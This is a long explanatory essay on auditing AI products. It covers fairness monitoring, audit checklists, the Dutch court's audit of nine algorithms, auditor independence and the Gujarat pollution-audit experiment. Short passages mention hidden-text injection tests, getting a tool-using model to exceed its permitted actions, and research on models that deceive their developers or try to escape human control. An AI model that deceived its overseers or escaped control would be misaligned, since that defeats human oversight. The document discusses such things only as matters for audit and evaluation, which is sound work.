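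Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated conventional tests on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. Uncorrected tests sometimes found unfairness sooner, but they raised far too many false alarms. For a given rate of false alarms, the betting method was almost always the fastest. It also worked when a fair model was replaced by an unfair one after 400 rounds. The method can use samples that over-represent some applicants, as long as the auditor knows the sampling rates, but it then takes longer.

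The auditor could instead test for a breach of the four-fifths rule by multiplying group A's result by 0.8 before subtracting group B's. Pass rates of 40% and 30% break the rule, but the auditor would need about 5,500 pairs to show it, even with a well-chosen bet. The method can also miss a brief gap, such as one caused by a faulty update that the integrator quickly reverses.

Researchers have adapted the approach to other problems:

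- *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses it to detect changes in a language model's behaviour, which could help an integrator whose supplier updates the model.
- *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) applies it to many streams of data at once, which would suit an integrator with many customers.
- *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses a related method to monitor a credit model every month. It is designed so that a general rise in defaults, as in a recession, doesn't cause an alarm by itself.

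### Auditing as the monitoring of constraint violations

Vadlamani and colleagues would apply the approach they suggest for safety to every audit criterion. They would treat auditing as a statistical problem of monitoring "constraint violations under uncertainty", where a constraint is any property the product must have, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Someone would intervene when the estimated risk of a violation exceeds a set limit, and the results would guide the next update to the product.

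This is a useful way to organise monitoring because it requires a company to state the limit in advance and report its uncertainty. But it comes from a position paper, and its hardest problems remain unsolved. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that safety requirements are vague, that correct answers may be missing, and that companies' data and logging systems are fragmented. An auditor who sees a bad hiring decision may also be unable to tell whether the screener or the human recruiter caused it.

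Statistics alone can't solve the problem of missing answers. Logging more hires won't show an employer how many good applicants its screener rejected. To find out, the employer has to pay for someone to review rejected applicants.

Drift can also undermine some of the statistical methods. Vadlamani and colleagues' main example, Conformal Fairness, assumes that the audit data are "exchangeable" with the data used to calibrate the method, meaning roughly that shuffling the two sets together would not affect the analysis. If applicants have changed since the calibration, that assumption fails just when monitoring matters most. The betting test does not rely on this assumption, but it still needs a measurable constraint and the relevant data.

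Vadlamani and colleagues would call an audit successful if the information it provides leads to a model that passes. That standard seems too weak because a developer could tune the product to the monitored statistic without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping some tests private and changing them regularly.

### Fixed intervals, triggers and continuous checks

An audit at fixed intervals is predictable and can catch slow changes that nobody thought to monitor. But if a fault is equally likely to begin at any time of year, a yearly audit will find it after six months on average. A trigger, such as a model update or a serious incident, brings the next audit forward. Triggers work well for sudden changes, but gradual drift has no obvious starting event, and a company may call a major update minor to avoid the cost of an audit. Continuous automated checks are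 the fastest but cover only what someone has automated. They could detect a falling pass rate within days but could not detect that managers had begun to discourage complaints.

Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend assessing frontier developers' slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring model behaviour and configuration continuously. This combination seems right for most products, although Rao and colleagues found that practitioners have not agreed on how often to evaluate or what should trigger a new evaluation.

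### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit finding state the conditions on which it depends and lapse when they no longer hold. Other industries have similar rules. An aviation organisation whose activities change so that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. For the screener, the finding that its impact ratio is at least 0.8 might remain valid only while:

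- the extractor, model, instructions and cut-off are the audited versions
- the employer uses the product for the same kinds of job
- two-column résumés make up less than 40% of applications
- the monitoring test has not reported a breach of the four-fifths rule
- less than 12 months have passed since the audit

If a condition fails, the integrator should tell everyone who relies on the finding. A lapsed finding means that the old evidence no longer shows that the screener is fair, not that the screener has become unfair. Other findings may still hold, since a new extractor would invalidate the finding about pass rates but not one about how the supplier collected its training data.

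It is hard to decide which changes to a system call for a new audit. Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies update their systems far more often than most regulated industries change their products, and that there is no consensus on how large a change should require a new certification. If correcting a spelling mistake on the upload page invalidated the whole audit, the integrator would have a reason to leave faults unfixed.

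A practical compromise is to run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 recent applications before each update. The finding could stand if fewer than 1% of pass-or-reject decisions change and no group's impact ratio falls by more than 0.02. Otherwise, it would lapse until the auditor repeated the relevant tests. The auditor should choose these limits and regularly replace the applications so that they reflect current applicants.

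### How often to check each part

A reasonable rule is to check each part often enough to catch a fault before it harms more people than the company is prepared to accept. Suppose the screener handles 10,000 applications a month and a plausible extractor fault would wrongly reject 2% of them, or 200 people. If the integrator and employer will accept at most 50 wrongful rejections, they need to check the extractor at least once a week. Automated checks cost little, so a daily check would be better. If a part changes only when someone deliberately alters it, the best time to test it is before the change goes live.

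| Part of the screener | When to check it |
|---|---|
| Unreadable files, missing scores and the overall pass rate | Every day, automatically |
| Pass rates by group | After every application, with a sequential test |
| Mix of résumé formats and types of job | Every month |
| Qualified applicants whom the screener rejected | Every month, from a random sample |
| Extractor, model, instructions and cut-off | Before every change, plus unannounced checks that the versions match |
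| Whether scores predict job performance | Every six months, as assessments arrive |
| Staff training, complaint handling and the monitoring itself | Every year, in the full audit |

A small employer may not receive enough applications for these checks to be informative. The integrator could combine data from many employers to look for faults in the shared software, but the combined figures could hide a problem at one of them. Each employer would still need someone to read a few rejected applications every month.

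## What a regular audit should check

A full yearly audit has to cover what daily monitoring can't measure, such as whether anyone has the authority to switch a product off and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. Auditors can draw their checks from a catalogue published by five national audit offices and a checklist on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) website.

### The two published lists

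Supreme audit institutions audit national governments. In October 2020 those of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint paper and audit catalogue for machine learning, according to Benítez Palma's *Auditores de algoritmos* (2021). Beckstrom's summary, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, lists its main topics as project management and governance, data, model development, and fairness. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from Germany's Bundesrechnungshof describes a tool that comes with it and produces a questionnaire for a particular audit.

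Britain's National Audit Office describes the problems that the catalogue addresses. Developers often optimise one score and neglect the law, transparency and fairness. The officials who will use a model may not tell the developers what they need, so the model can slow routine work. Agencies also buy models that they don't know how to maintain. A newer catalogue, which Brazil's audit office helped to write, also covers change control and monitoring in live use, according to the National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*.

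Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (January 2023) has more than 100 questions, grouped by topic and linked to articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It was commissioned by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, but gives the author's views, not necessarily the board's. The auditor first collects basic facts about the model and maps the decisions it influences. The auditor then looks for points where bias could enter, from the choice of training data to the way people act on the output, and tests for it.

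Both lists include the same essentials: a clear purpose, named people in charge, records that an outsider can follow, no more personal data than necessary, and fair treatment of different groups. Both also cover the systems around the model as well as the model itself.

They differ in emphasis because their authors have different jobs. Public auditors want to know whether a system is worth its cost, and the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide*, from May 2026, devotes one of its three main parts to that question. Galdon Clavell pays more attention to the people affected, including whether they can object to a decision and ask for a person to review it. She acknowledges that an audit of an existing system doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. Her checklist partly makes up for this because it includes a question about whether the organisation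 compared the system with less risky alternatives.

Public auditors also differ on how much expertise an audit requires. Beckstrom argues that highly specialised knowledge isn't always necessary if the documentation is good, because much of the work resembles any project audit. The National Audit Office expects auditors to understand common programming languages and cloud services. Beckstrom's view fits checks on responsibilities and contracts, but measuring a model's performance by group takes technical skill.

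### The twelve checks

The table combines the two lists and adds tests and failure conditions, because most of the published questions don't specify them.

| Check | Evidence to request | Test to run | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and legal basis | The written purpose, the legal basis for using personal data, and a comparison with alternatives | Compare the written purpose with a sample of real uses | Customers use the product for something outside its purpose, or the company has no legal basis |
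| 2. Responsibilities | A list of who is in charge of each stage, and contracts with suppliers | Describe a fault to each person on the list and ask what they would do | Nobody has the authority to suspend the product, or a contract leaves a necessary task to no one |
| 3. Components and versions | An inventory of every component, its version and its supplier | Follow one case through the live product and compare each step with the inventory | The product uses a component or version that isn't in the inventory |
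| 4. Changes since the last audit | The change log, with approvals and test results | Pick changes at random and look for their tests; compare the current versions with last year's | A change is missing from the log or went live without its required tests |
| 5. Data quality and rights | Sources, permissions, and rules for cleaning and deleting data | Compare a sample of records with the originals; count the cases that enter and leave | Cases disappear, errors exceed the limit, or the company lacks the right to use some data |
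| 6. Model performance | Earlier results, overall and by group, with the underlying data | Repeat the main tests on data that the developers did not use | The model misses a pass mark, overall or for any group |
| 7. Integration and end-to-end behaviour | A diagram of the connections, and error logs | Submit normal and faulty inputs where users would submit them | A technical error leads to a decision against someone |
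| 8. Human oversight | Instructions, training records and figures on how often people overrule the product | Plant errors among real cases | Reviewers miss more errors than the limit allows or can't change the outcome |
| 9. Security and privacy | Access rights, a privacy risk assessment and past security tests | Try to change a setting from an account that shouldn't allow it; attack the product as an outsider | An unauthorised person can see data or alter decisions |
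| 10. Logs, incidents and complaints | Decision logs, the incident register and all complaints | Reconstruct random decisions; trace complaints to their outcome | The log can't explain a decision, or a serious incident is missing from the register |
| 11. Notice and appeal | The notices people receive, and records of appeals | Submit test appeals | People don't learn that the product affected them, or nobody can reverse a wrong decision |
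| 12. Earlier findings | The last report, and proof of each repair | Repeat the tests that failed | The fault remains after its deadline |

The audit starts with four checks that establish what the auditor is examining and whether last year's results still apply. The fifth check comes before the performance tests because bad data can make the test results meaningless.

A useful product can still fail the first check. In 2017 the French Cour des Comptes audited the algorithms that allocated university places. Benítez Palma reports that the court called the platform a useful technical advance but found that it lacked transparency and did not comply with the education code.

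The auditor compares the number of inputs with the number of outcomes to check that no cases disappear. Suppose applicants upload 10,000 résumés to the screener. It passes 4,000, rejects 5,700 and sends 250 to a recruiter, which leaves 50 with no outcome. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that Dutch agencies did not always make this comparison. They often assumed that an algorithm was working correctly if it produced no error messages.

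*Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022) also explains how past policy can distort data. Suppose investigators once put more effort into catching benefit claimants who hid that they lived with a partner than into catching other kinds of fraud. A model trained on those cases will be better at predicting that kind of fraud. If most of those who commit it are women, the model will direct more checks at women, and those checks will uncover more violations by women. The auditor therefore needs to know how the organisation selected its past cases as well as whether it recorded them accurately.

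For the sixth check, Galdon Clavell recommends starting with both the difference and the ratio between two groups' rates. Pass rates of 40% and 30% have the same impact ratio as rates of 4% and 3%, but the first pair differs by 10 percentage points and the second by only 1.

### What language models add

Many questions in the two lists assume that the organisation or its contractor trained the model and can explain how. An integrator that buys a language model often can't explain how it was trained. For each of these questions, the auditor should record whether the supplier provided evidence, made an unverified statement, or refused to answer. If the code is inaccessible, Galdon Clavell suggests reverse engineering or a zero-knowledge proof.

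Several of the twelve checks also need to cover more:

- **Components:** The inventory needs to include the system instructions, the documents that the model can retrieve, its tools and filters, and the supplier's exact name for the model version.
- **Data rights:** The auditor has to find out whether the supplier keeps the text it receives or trains on it. An applicant who sends a résumé to an employer may not expect another company to store it.
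- **Performance:** A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor should submit each test case several times and compare the spread with a limit set in advance.
- **Integration:** If the model can operate other software, the auditor needs a list of its permitted actions and should try to make it exceed them. The Swiss Federal Audit Office warns that an error by such a system has a direct effect on operations.
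- **Security:** The hidden-text test should cover every kind of document that the model reads, such as web pages and emails.

The first check is also harder for a general-purpose assistant, because customers will find uses that its maker never listed. The auditor could examine a sample of real requests and ask the company which of those uses it supports, tolerates or blocks.

### The nine Dutch algorithms

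Public auditors can examine a government's general readiness for AI, as 12 supreme audit institutions did in a joint audit that SAI Israel (2026) coordinated. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined individual algorithms instead and published the results in May 2022.

The court chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed most likely to be misused. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies. The court deliberately weighted the sample towards risk, so it warned against generalizing to the whole government.

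The Netherlands Court of Audit assessed each algorithm with the framework from its 2021 report *Understanding algorithms*. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls, with ethical questions spread across all four. The court scored the risk that remained after each organisation's precautions. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important element, such as access rights, bias in the data or supervision of a supplier.

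Six of the nine failed:

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result and main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
| Driver testing agency | Helps to decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be wrong | Passed |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps to decide applications for housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
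| Social Insurance Bank | Helps to decide applications for state pensions | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses the risk of applications for COVID-19 business support | Failed: weak IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Helps to judge the quality of passport photographs | Failed: no clear agreement with the supplier, no privacy assessment, no way to verify the results |
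| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed: no agreement with the supplier about who was responsible for what |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no check for bias, no privacy assessment, more data than necessary |

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) found that the most widespread problem was access control. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Privacy was handled better, with assessments for seven of the nine.

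The passport photograph algorithm shows why contracts matter. The identity office had outsourced the algorithm's development and management without clear terms about how it should work, so the office couldn't check whether the algorithm still did its job or judged everyone's photographs correctly. By contrast, the agency that handles traffic fines had a written agreement with its data supplier and regularly monitored the supplier's performance.

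Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees and searches. Both complex ones failed, but so did four of the simple ones. The audit is therefore better evidence about how organisations manage automated decisions than about machine learning.

The court also pointed out that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. From 2013, the benefits department used a separate risk model to choose applications for manual review. It stopped in July 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law, and the data protection authority judged the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Without the model, the department needed more staff to check applications. Ending the discrimination was clearly right, but an auditor who recommends suspending a product should also find out what will replace it.

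The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the minister responsible for digital policy promised immediate action. The police and the migration service responded less favourably, and the court called their reactions "particularly worrying". The government later told parliament that it was preparing guidance on the use of algorithms, based partly on the court's framework, according to a document on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official publications website.

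Progress across the government has been slow. In October 2024 the court reported that Dutch agencies were using or had tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the risks of about half. Only 5% of the systems were in the official register of algorithms (Dutch News, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). In February 2026 justice ministry inspectors criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk of reoffending (Dutch News, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). Neither report shows whether the six organisations repaired the faults from 2022.

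### An annual plan for the résumé screener

The screener's auditor doesn't need to repeat every check every year. A Dutch governance guide, Berenschot's *Handreiking governance voor een verantwoorde toepassing van algoritmen*, separates periodic reviews from reviews after a substantial change, and so does the plan below. The numbers are invented. The auditor chooses five employers at random for the checks that involve customers.

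| Check | Every year | Only after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and legal basis | Compare the jobs that the five employers fill through the screener with its written purpose | Repeat the legal review if the integrator enters a new country or the law changes |
| 2. Responsibilities | Ask the engineer on call who can suspend automatic rejections | Review the contract if the integrator changes its model supplier |
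| 3. Components and versions | Match the live extractor, model, instructions and cut-off to the inventory | Record the new version and the date it went live |
| 4. Changes | Look for the test results of 20 changes picked at random | Run recent applications through the old and new versions and compare the decisions |
| 5. Data | Compare 100 extracted texts with the original files, and account for every upload | Review the training data if anyone retrains the model |
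| 6. Performance | Calculate impact ratios from the year's logs, and compare scores with job assessments | Repeat the paired-résumé test if the model or its instructions change |
| 7. Integration | Submit 200 private résumés through the upload page | Repeat the fault tests on any connection that changed |
| 8. Human oversight | Mix 40 planted errors into recruiters' normal work | Repeat the planted-error test if the recruiters' screen changes |
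| 9. Security and privacy | List everyone who can alter the cut-off, and try the latest hidden-text attacks | Test any new tool or data connection before launch |
| 10. Logs and complaints | Reconstruct 50 random decisions and trace 20 complaints | Confirm that old records are still readable if the logging software changes |
| 11. Notice and appeal | Submit one test appeal to each of the five employers | Check new notices with a few applicants |
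| 12. Earlier findings | Repeat every test that failed last year | Retest a serious fault as soon as the integrator reports a repair |

The yearly column covers things that can get worse even if nobody changes the product, such as recruiters' attention or the handling of complaints. It also includes a version comparison, because an integrator could otherwise avoid the tests in the last column by not reporting a change.

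The auditor can calculate whether a sample is large enough. Suppose the integrator made 40 changes during the year and four of them skipped their tests. The chance that a random sample of 10 includes none of those four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

The auditor would therefore catch at least one of them about 70% of the time, or about 95% of the time with a sample of 20 changes. If 5% of decisions cannot be reconstructed from the logs, a sample of 50 decisions will include at least one of them about 92% of the time.

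Five appeals can show whether the process works at all, for example whether anybody replies, but they are too few to estimate how often appeals succeed.

### Grading, reporting and following up findings

Like the framework by Kim and colleagues, the Dutch court's rule lets the weakest area decide the overall result. But a bare "fail" doesn't distinguish poor control of staff accounts from a model that nobody has tested for bias. The auditor should therefore grade each finding as well as the product. A simple scale for the screener might be:

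| Grade | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The fault is harming people now, or could do so at any time with nobody able to stop it | The product rejects applicants whose résumés it can't read | Suspend automatic rejections within a day |
| Major | The product misses a pass mark or lacks a required control, but the auditor has no evidence of serious harm | Three of the 20 sampled changes skipped their tests | Repair within 60 days |
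| Minor | A control works but has a gap that is unlikely to affect decisions | The inventory gives an old name for a supplier | Repair before the next audit |

The auditor should agree on this scale with the integrator before testing begins, as with the pass marks. If the auditor couldn't complete a test, the report should list it separately as inconclusive.

A written finding needs a criterion, the evidence, the cause, the effect, and an action with an owner and a deadline. For the skipped tests, it might read:

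- **Criterion:** Every change to the extractor needs a test on all common résumé layouts.
- **Evidence:** Three of 20 sampled changes had no such test.
- **Cause:** The release software lets engineers skip it.
- **Effect:** A faulty extractor could reject qualified applicants.
- **Action:** The head of engineering will make the test compulsory by 1 March.

The right fix depends on why the tests were missed. Running the three missing tests would fill those gaps, but engineers could still skip the next one.

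The integrator should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors. If it still disagrees with a finding, the report can include its reply. The Dutch court printed the minister's response to its audit, followed by its own comments on that response.

Galdon Clavell recommends three kinds of report. An internal report, which the company need not publish, records the problems and possible remedies in detail. A public report describes the system, the method, the improvements and any further recommendations. It also proposes how often to repeat the audit and which measures to use. Periodic reports show whether the company has continued to test and repair the system.

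She also expects algorithm auditors, unlike financial auditors, to propose fixes and monitor them. This can get problems fixed sooner, but an auditor who designed a fix has an interest in finding that it worked. For a critical finding, someone else should repeat the test.

A finding should stay open until the product passes the test it failed. A new policy or a manager's promise isn't enough to close it. If the integrator decides not to fix a minor fault, a named executive should accept the risk in writing until a fixed date, when the auditor should raise the fault again. An overdue critical finding should go to the integrator's board and to every employer that uses the screener.

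The auditor may have no power to enforce any of this. The Dutch court could only urge the responsible minister to make the police and the migration service act. Regulators have more options. *Algorithmic audit*, by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, suggests that regulators could use their powers when an audit identifies harm. For a private product, a customer can have similar influence if its contract lets it suspend payment while a critical finding is unresolved.

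### Whether checklists reward paperwork

Many questions in Galdon Clavell's checklist are about whether a company has a procedure or document. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a "yes" to all of them would not show that the product treats people fairly. Vague criteria make the problem worse. *Computer Weekly*'s article *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices* reports that Anna Thomas, director of the Institute for the Future of Work, told a British parliamentary committee that auditing tools rarely define equality and fairness explicitly. The article also includes a warning that unclear standards help companies give a false impression of rigorous vetting.

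The running example in the Swiss Federal Audit Office's guide unintentionally illustrates the problem. It is a tool that pre-selects applicants for government jobs. During planning, officials require it to pre-select at least 90% of applications correctly. In testing, its accuracy is 85%. Once it is in use, an alert goes off only if accuracy falls below 80%. If these figures measure the same thing, as they seem to, the tool entered service below its target and the alert would not reveal the shortfall. An auditor who only confirmed that officials had set a target, tested the model and installed an alert would have found nothing wrong.

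The Dutch audit has a related limitation, because it checked whether organisations had taken steps to reduce the risks but did not measure how often their algorithms made wrong or unfair decisions. An algorithm could therefore pass and still make wrong decisions. Most of the organisations had not checked for bias, so the court could not rule out that some of the algorithms disadvantaged particular groups.

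Missing paperwork can still be a serious fault. The identity office couldn't verify its photograph algorithm because its contract lacked the necessary terms, and a one-day test of the algorithm would not have fixed that. The objection is strongest when a document is the only evidence that a product behaves well.

One remedy is for auditors to require a test, where one is possible, before they pass a check, though they could still fail it on documents alone. A training certificate would not show that recruiters can catch the screener's mistakes, but testing them with the 40 planted errors could. A missing certificate would still be a finding.

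The auditor also needs some evidence that the company did not supply. Galdon Clavell describes an optional "adversarial audit", in which the auditor interviews users, collects data from them or creates fake profiles. She highly recommends it for high-risk systems, partly because it can show whether the company's information was accurate. It should be compulsory for the screener, since a wrongly rejected applicant has little chance of discovering the mistake. The private résumés in the annual plan are one part of such an audit, and interviews with rejected applicants could be another.

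A long checklist can also take time that an auditor needs for testing. The Swiss Federal Audit Office tells auditors to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk and to record why they postponed the others. This is sensible as long as the auditor, not the company, makes that choice. The auditor could use some of the time saved, perhaps a fifth of the testing budget, to look for faults not on any list, and add any serious ones to the next year's plan.

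## Who should carry out audits

A good auditor needs access to the system, the skill to test it, independence from the company that built it, and some way to get faults fixed. No group that audits algorithms is strong on all four.

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to compel a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Almost everything | Knows the product best, but may share its builders' assumptions | Low, because the company employs them | Whatever the company gives them, such as a right to block a launch |
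| Paid external firm | What the contract allows | Often strong on controls and records, less so on models | Weak if the company can replace the firm | None, though a bad report may cost the company customers |
| Non-profit evaluator | What it can negotiate | Strong on models, but with few staff | Better if it takes no fee, though it still depends on the company for access | None beyond publicity |
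| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | May lack specialists | High, apart from political pressure | Fines and orders, where the law provides them |
| Public audit office | Deep inside government, little elsewhere | Strong on management and spending | High | Recommendations to ministers and parliament |
| Academic researchers | Usually the public product | Strong on methods, but slow | High unless the company funds them | Publicity |
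| Journalists | Public records, sources and the public product | Good at finding the people affected, uneven on statistics | High | Publicity |
| Users and people affected | Their own results | Know the consequences, but rarely see the overall pattern | High, with a stake in the outcome | Complaints and lawsuits |

Auditors usually get deep access from the company, which can also withdraw it. ProPublica analysed COMPAS risk scores without permission from their developer, Northpointe, but it could not make a court stop using them. Even the Netherlands Court of Audit, which had internal access to the police software it examined, could only urge a minister to act. A regulator can have both access and the power to require changes, but only if a law grants them.

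### Who argues for which mix

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to check frontier AI developers. They doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, staff and speed, and they point out that companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. Where no single organisation has all the necessary skills, they suggest that several form a consortium. Some of Brundage's colleagues work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or UL Solutions, all of which could gain work from such a system.

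The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, gives outsiders a smaller role. They can confirm a developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. In its view, outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones, and developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Internal teams know their systems best, but this arrangement also lets developers refuse outside scrutiny.

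Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model comes too late, because a dangerous model could do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors the model and responds to warning signs, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. Apollo Research offers this kind of evaluation itself, but its point about timing is sound, because a company can use a model internally for months before any customer sees it.

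Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing the risk of losing control of AI. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, so an auditor who reports "the risk is low" offers a judgement that readers can't check. Cotra would rather have companies publish the evidence so that many people can argue about it and standards can develop.

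Buck, a Redwood researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes producing facts from analysing evidence. For the résumé screener, one firm might attack the upload page with hidden text, and another might read all the test results and judge whether the product is fit to sell. These tasks take different skills, and Buck doubts that one organisation should do both. He also expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the relevant facts and the company to report the rest. Splitting the tasks between firms seems sensible for frontier developers, because there is so much evidence to analyse, but a small integrator would probably find it cheaper to hire one firm for both.

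### When the audited company chooses and pays

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as the first "embedded" evaluator of its frontier models, meaning Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither exists yet.

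Letting a company choose and pay its own auditor can distort results even if nobody lies. The company can pick the audit firm with the easiest tests, so firms with a reputation for leniency will win more work. A firm that depends on one large client also has a reason to give that client the benefit of the doubt.

Credit ratings offer some evidence on how the source of payment affects an auditor's judgment. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

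### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

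The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the plants under the old system and randomly assigned the rest to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
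3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very clean result. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

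Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, as 15 of the 34 firms did in the second year. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under the two systems. The change in incentives therefore explains the improvement better than a change in who did the audits.

Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audit visits, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. Those plants were most at risk from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

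Every plant in the new system received all four changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe its auditor even if the official fee was high. Without random assignment, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency. And an honest auditor would lose money if the fee didn't cover the measurements. They also found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further.

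### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The table compares what each part of the reform would need for two kinds of AI audit.

| Part of the reform | Résumé screeners | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | Possible, if someone keeps a list of qualified firms | Difficult, because few organisations can do the work |
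| Central payment | Vendors could pay into a shared fund | Possible, but no such fund exists |
| Unannounced rechecks | A second auditor could recalculate impact ratios from the same logs | Possible for test scores, much harder for a judgement about overall risk |
| Penalties for bad results | Discrimination law applies, though it is changing in the United States | Depends on the jurisdiction, and much of the oversight is voluntary |

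Rechecks worked in Gujarat because both inspectors could measure the same chimney. Two auditors of the screener could likewise count unreadable files and get nearly the same number. But two auditors judging whether a frontier model might deceive its developers could honestly disagree, so a difference between them would not prove that either was biased. A pay bonus for agreement could even discourage an auditor from reporting an unusual danger.

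Suppose an audit firm examines 15 hiring products in a year and falsifies three reports. If someone rechecks three of the 15 at random, the chance of missing every false report is

(12 × 11 × 10) ÷ (15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 0.48

The firm would therefore face about a 52% chance of exposure in one year and 77% over two. That would deter most firms if they would lose their licence if exposed, but not if they only had to correct the report.

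The experiment is strong evidence that who pays auditors affects how honestly they report measurable facts. It is weaker evidence that honest audits alone will make AI products safer, because the plants that cut their pollution were overseen by a regulator that could close them.

### Accreditation and other remedies

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguishes certification, which recognises a person's competence, from accreditation, which assesses an organisation. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, with several tiers and specialist endorsements, for auditors of frontier AI. Anyone hiring an auditor could then distinguish firms qualified to test language models from those qualified only to review documents.

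Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI auditing, standards and training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each. They generally supported certification and accreditation, but disagreed about who should provide them. Some feared that certification would not make practice consistent enough to improve audits, and some found that technical standards narrowed what they could examine. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet" and recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, because checking a bank's model takes different knowledge from checking a social media feed.

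Evidence from Gujarat supports their caution. Auditors there already needed a certificate, which the regulator had to renew every two years, and each team of four had to hold specified science and engineering degrees. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. Under those rules, 29% of audits still contained a false reading. Qualifications matter, but they did little while plants chose and paid their auditors and nobody rechecked the work.

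Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could do those rechecks. It would be modelled on the American board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. But Duflo and colleagues note that American companies kept the right to choose and pay their auditors after that reform. A board for AI would therefore also need rechecks or random assignment of auditors to have the effect seen in Gujarat.

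Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't change the auditor's incentives. A cooling-off period addresses another incentive, the prospect of a job with the audited company. If the screener's auditor hopes to become the integrator's head of compliance, a harsh report could spoil their chances, so a rule might bar such a move for two years. Brundage and colleagues want the rule to apply in both directions, which would also prevent a former employee of the integrator from immediately auditing their own work.

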